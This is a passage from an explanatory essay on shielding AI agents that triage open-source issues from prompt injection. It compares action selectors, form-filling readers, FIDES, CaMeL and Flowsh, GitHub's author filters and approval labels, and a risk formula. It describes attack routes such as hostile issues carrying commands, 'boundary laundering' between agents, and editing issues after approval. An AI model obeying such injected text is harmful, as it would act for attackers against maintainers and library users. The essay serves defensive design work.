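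A maintainer who opened the school secretary's issue could treat it the same way. She would learn that a meeting invitation can start a program, ignore the pasted command, and fix the flaw because fixing flaws is already one of the project's goals. Nobody can rely on a language model to do this, because it receives the facts and the command in one stream of text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes safeguards in the software around the model. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Designers can block the agent that reads the text from taking dangerous actions, or reserve those actions for a separate agent that never sees it.

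Neither method stops people from lying. A stranger can still report a fault that doesn't exist, just as a hoax caller can send a fire engine to the wrong street. At best, designers can hope to limit the damage from a hostile message to what a false report could do.

### An agent that can only label and comment

The simplest design lets the agent read everything but do very little. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes how this works in Agentic Workflows, where the agent can read the repository but can't write to it. When the agent tries to add a label or post a comment, the system queues the request, and ordinary software checks it after the agent has stopped. The software drops any kind of action that the maintainers didn't list, limits how many actions one run may take (three pull requests, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. These checks follow fixed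 rules, so instructions in a hostile issue can't change them.

The agent also holds no credentials. Separate programs keep them and pass on its requests, and a firewall limits which websites the agent can contact.

A comment can still do damage if the agent has read something private, as in the GitLost test. An agent that reads strangers' issues and answers in public should therefore have access only to public material.

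Even then, a hostile issue could make the agent mislabel reports or give users bad advice in the project's name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version, the "action selector", in which the model can only choose from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results. The calendar library's agent might choose between asking for a version number, thanking the reporter and giving the private address for security reports. An attacker could make it send the wrong reply but couldn't write a new one. The dentist would get a less helpful answer unless the maintainers had prepared a question about time zones.

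Maintainers can also choose certain labels as "approval labels", which let a message past another agent's author filter. One of GitHub Next's examples is "triaged", which a sorting agent might attach. If the sorting agent can use that label, an attacker could write an issue that gets the agent to approve it, and the issue could then reach an agent that changes code.

Comments carry a similar risk. GitHub ranks github-actions, the account that workflows normally post under, as a trusted bot. If the sorting agent quotes a stranger in a comment from that account, an agent with the default filter may receive the stranger's words as "approved". Maintainers can easily keep approval labels off the sorting agent's list, but keeping strangers' words out of its comments is harder because the comments may be meant to summarise what people wrote.

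### Does Repo Assist see everyone?

GitHub recommends that public repositories start with a workflow called Repo Assist. According to GitHub's guide to automated upkeep, it runs on every new issue or pull request, adds labels and comments, and "sees all incoming content", including content from untrusted users, so that nothing is silently ignored.

The same guide sets the workflow's minimum level to "unapproved". According to GitHub's reference page, that level hides people who have no association with the project. The claim is wrong with these settings, because the dentist's issue would start a run of an agent that couldn't read it.

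The claim could still be true if the workflow passed the text of each new issue to the agent without going through the gateway. But the guide doesn't describe such a route, and it would defeat the purpose of the filter.

GitHub argues that "unapproved" is safe here because the agent's outputs are limited. If a hostile issue persuaded the agent to open a pull request, the system would reject the attempt. The same argument supports "none" equally well, provided the agent can only label and comment. Another version of GitHub's reference page lists triage bots among the intended uses of "none", with appropriate safeguards.

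However, Repo Assist may do more than that. Syme's *Repo Assist* (2026) describes a workflow that also proposes fixes and makes engineering improvements, which a maintainer then reviews. For an agent that can do this, "unapproved" is an understandable compromise. A project could instead run two agents, one that reads everybody and only attaches labels, and another that proposes fixes and reads only what the maintainers have approved.

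### A reader that fills in a form

The agent that proposes fixes still needs to know something about what the dentist wrote. In 2023 Simon Willison suggested dividing the work between two models. One reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the other has tools but never sees the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that needs information from outside documentation. The first model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted description, in which function names might be limited to 30 characters, and the coding agent sees only that description. The coding agent therefore doesn't get the explanations and examples, which are often the most useful parts.

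For issues, the reader could fill in a form. Suppose the form records whether the report includes steps to reproduce the fault (yes or no), which of eight parts of the library it concerns, and which of four levels of severity fits best. There are only

2 × 8 × 4 = 64

ways to fill it in. An attacker who completely controlled the reader could do no more than choose one of the 64, and the maintainers could check beforehand that none of them would lead the coding agent to do anything terrible. A box for free text would remove this guarantee.

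*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system built on the same idea. It ranks types of answer by how much information each can carry, from least to most: yes or no, a choice from a list, and free text. A project's rules can let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source influence an important action but block free text from doing so.

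Giving each message its own reader also helps. An issue containing an instruction to mark every other report as a duplicate then has no effect on the others, because its reader never sees them. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of CVs, a hidden instruction could raise the applicant's own score but couldn't lower anyone else's. Ordinary software can then count the completed forms. A maintainer who asked for the main complaints would get a count that included outsiders, and the clock fault would rank above the slow tests. An attacker could still distort the count by opening many issues, and counting each account only once wouldn't help much because new accounts are easy to create.

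The reader is least useful for reports that nobody expected. It could record that the dentist has a serious problem with time zones, but not that only her repeating appointments move, unless someone had thought to put that on the form. For security flaws, it might be enough to add a question asking whether the report might describe one. If the reader answers "yes", the software can alert a maintainer to read the secretary's issue, and the pasted command never reaches an agent that can publish anything. Attackers could waste the maintainers' time by setting off false alarms.

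A separate reader gives less protection in jobs that need free text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an injection can't add actions to a plan fixed in advance, but it can make the reader give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one example, the injection makes a reader with access to private notes copy them into a reply that the plan sends.

### Tracking where each value came from

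To prevent that leak, the system has to know that the reply contains private notes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps such a record. Suppose a maintainer asks it to send her team a summary of the week's reports about time zones. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A planning model sees her request, but none of the reports, and writes a short program to carry it out.
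2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the reports in variables that the planning model can't see, and a separate model summarises them.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, a policy written by the developers checks these records and allows or blocks the action.

FIDES also labels data by source, but it doesn't require a complete plan at the start. Its labels include trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted:

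T ⊔ U = U,

where ⊔ means combining two labels. The planner can leave the dentist's report in a variable and put questions about it to a separate reader. It can also read the report directly, but then everything it decides afterwards is untrusted, and the policy blocks important actions such as changing code. GitHub's filter decides what an agent may read before it starts, whereas FIDES lets the agent read and then restricts what it may do.

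Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with teams of agents. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, extended the ideas behind FIDES to agents that run commands on a computer, by tracking which files and web pages each command reads. The table compares agents with and without each system. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best:

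| System | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
| CaMeL extended to messages between agents | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points lower |
| Flowsh, with nobody to approve blocked actions | 100% → 0% | 94% → 59% |

These systems stop nearly every attack, but they also stop a lot of useful work. In the FIDES tests, which used simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, most failures were on tasks the policy is meant to block. Many of the banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and do what it said. An agent that simply carried out the dentist's suggestions would fail for the same reason.

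CaMeL had more trouble when a result showed that another step was needed, because the program the agent had already written didn't include that step. If the dentist mentioned that the fault disappears in an older version of the library, a good investigator would try that version, but CaMeL would do so only if the planning model had provided for it beforehand. Better models plan better, and the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points with CaMeL on each agent, compared with 21.6 for all five models.

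In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent put words from an untrusted source into its instructions to a second agent, which treated them as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". A sorting agent whose comments rank as "approved" could give a stranger's words that status in much the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extended version of CaMeL passes outside text to the second agent separately from its instructions, and it stopped the remaining attacks.

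GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, but the attacks may have been too weak. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's protection depends less on the model, though its current software can miss some indirect influences, such as when an untrusted value determines which of two trusted values the program uses.

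Kim and colleagues made their test harsher. Once an attacker's text reached the model, they let the attacker choose everything the model wrote. Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks. Its completion rate depended on what each task involved:

| Data the task needed | Runs completed, with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, some of it confidential | 15 of 15 |
| Some untrusted, all public | 6 of 6 |
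| Some untrusted, some confidential | 6 of 27 |

All the failures came from tasks that mixed untrusted material with secrets. This is encouraging for open-source projects, where the code and issues are usually public. An agent that reads strangers' messages but no secrets might lose very little, although the six successful runs in the third row covered only two tasks.

### Approving an action or endorsing a message

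Some of the blocked work can go ahead if a human approves it. When Kim and colleagues added an ideal approver, who refused every action that an attack had influenced and allowed everything else, Flowsh completed 88% of the runs. It asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an agent that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe.

Real approvers are less reliable. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after enough requests. Asking less often should help. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the approver hadn't clicked through harmless requests beforehand. But Kim and colleagues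 haven't tested whether real people make better decisions with Flowsh.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the agent ask the user to endorse a whole email, as an alternative to approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once and let the agent do them all, or approve the ten actions one by one. With this option and better planning, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES.

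Endorsing a message saves time but demands more care than approving an action. A person approving an action can see what the agent is about to do, whereas an endorser has to notice any hostile instruction in the message, including invisible text, before the agent has done anything suspicious.

### How maintainers let one outsider through

GitHub's author filter relies on endorsements too. Maintainers can use them to raise an outsider's message, or everything she writes, to "approved":

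| Method | What it lets through | What a maintainer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval label | One issue or pull request | Read it and attach the label |
| Reaction | One issue, pull request or comment | Read it and click a thumbs-up or heart |
| Trusted-user list | Everything that person writes | Add her name, and keep the list up to date |

Reactions work only if the maintainers turn the feature on, and by default only reactions from owners, members and collaborators count. None of these methods raises a message above "approved", so an agent set to "merged" still won't see it.

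Maintainers may disagree about a message, or change their minds about a person. GitHub Next applies the rules in this order:

1. The author's role sets the starting level.
2. The trusted-user list can raise it.
3. An approval label can raise it.
4. An endorsing reaction can raise it.
5. A disapproving reaction lowers it, whatever the previous three steps did.
6. The blocklist hides the message, whatever anyone else has done.

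GitHub also offers refusal labels, which lower a message to "none" and override both approval labels and the trusted-user list.

This order favours caution, which is sensible for a security filter, but it lets one careless click hide a report that others have endorsed. The default signs of disapproval are a thumbs-down and a confused face. If five maintainers endorse the dentist's report and a sixth adds a confused face because she can't follow one sentence, agents at the default level stop seeing it. People also use a thumbs-up to mean "I have this problem too", so a maintainer might endorse a hostile issue without checking it for instructions.

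Endorsements have two other weaknesses. An issue's author can edit it after a maintainer approves it, and GitHub's guide doesn't mention withdrawing the approval when that happens. The filter on preparatory steps, which run before the agent starts, also ignores approval labels and the trusted-user list. If a workflow collects its issues during those steps, the filter will still remove the dentist's report after a maintainer has approved it.

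All this takes time that the agent was supposed to save. If a maintainer needed one minute to check each of the 1,000 messages that outsiders send the calendar library in a year, the checks would take about 17 hours. Adding the dentist to the trusted-user list takes a moment and covers her future reports, but somebody has to notice that she deserves it.

The gateway's logs offer a cheaper check. A summary of each run counts the messages that the filter removed, by author and by the tool the agent was using, and GitHub Next suggests starting at "approved" and adjusting the level after looking at what went missing. The maintainer could read one removed message in ten, which would take less than two hours a year. If 20 people had reported the clock fault, the chance that her sample included at least one of them would be

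1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If only one person had reported a fault, the chance of the sample including that report would be 10%. Sampling works well for finding complaints that many outsiders share, but it is likely to miss a single warning like Khan's.

### How rare must attacks be?

A project that can't check every message has to decide whether its agent should read strangers at all. Let p be the chance that a message is hostile, V the value of reading an honest one, and L the expected loss from reading a hostile one. On average, reading a message gains

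(1 − p)V − pL.

The agent should read it if this is more than zero, which means

p < V / (V + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest message is worth 20 and a hostile one causes an average loss of 200,000, because the agent can publish new versions of the library. The limit is then about 0.01%, or one hostile message in 10,000. If the maintainers cut the agent's powers until the average loss is only 200, the limit rises to about 9%. In the earlier example, 1% of outsiders' messages were hostile, which is about a hundred times the first limit but well below the second.

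Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and L combines the two in the same way. Better defences have reduced the likelihood, but Anthropic notes that the possible damage grows as agents get more access. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) reports that defences cut the share of successful attacks from 73.2% to 8.7% in tests on older models. The same proportional reduction would lower the loss of 200,000 to about 24,000 and raise the limit to roughly 0.08%, still far below 1%. Taking away the agent's power to publish lowers the loss and raises the limit much more.

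The value of a message also depends on whose benefit the project counts. Suppose that 5 of the 20 goes to the operator, meaning the maintainers who run the agent, and 15 to the sender:

| Loss from a hostile message | Benefit counted | Limit | If 5% of messages are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Everyone's (20) | 0.01% | Refuse |
| 200 | The operator's only (5) | 2.4% | Refuse |
| 200 | Everyone's (20) | 9.1% | Read |

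With 5% of messages hostile and a loss of 200, an operator who ignores the sender's benefit refuses to let the agent read, and one who counts it fully agrees. She doesn't have to go that far. If she gives the sender's benefit a weight w between 0 and 1, she should let the agent read when

0.95(5 + 15w) > 0.05 × 200,

which is true for any w above about 0.37. So she could care about the dentist's interests less than half as much as her own and still let her in.

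Under these assumptions, though, limiting the agent's powers matters more than whether the operator counts the sender's interests. Counting those interests raises the tolerable share of hostile messages almost fourfold, while cutting the agent's powers raises it about 900-fold. If 1% of messages are hostile, the weak agent should read strangers' messages and the powerful agent should not, whether or not the operator counts the sender's interests.

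### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to what a project does. If the calendar library's maintainers announce that their agent reads input from everyone, more attackers may try to steer it. But they may lose interest if the agent can only attach labels, so limiting what it can do could lower p as well as L.

It also checks each message separately. An attacker can send the same hostile issue a hundred times with small changes, and if each version has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several messages that look harmless on their own. Honest messages can be related too, since many may report the same fault.

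V should include only what the project gains because the agent reads the message. The agent adds little beyond a faster reply if a maintainer reads every new issue by the next morning anyway, but it adds a great deal if nobody would have opened the secretary's issue for a month. An average value also doesn't show how much messages differ, since one warning like Khan's may be worth more than a year of ordinary reports.

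The most serious problem is that L includes harm to other people, which an operator may leave out just as easily as the sender's benefit. Suppose that 50 of the loss of 200 falls on the operator and 150 on the library's users. An operator who counts only her own gains and losses has a limit of

5 / (5 + 50) ≈ 9.1%,

the same as someone who counts everybody's, because she has ignored three quarters of both the benefit and the loss.

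The two omissions won't cancel out for an agent that can publish software, because almost all the damage would fall on users. If the operator bore only 2,000 of the 200,000 loss, her limit would be about 0.25%, which is 25 times the limit that takes everyone into account. If one message in 1,000 were hostile, she would let the agent read them all for a small benefit to her project, and the people whose calendar apps use the library would carry nearly all the risk.
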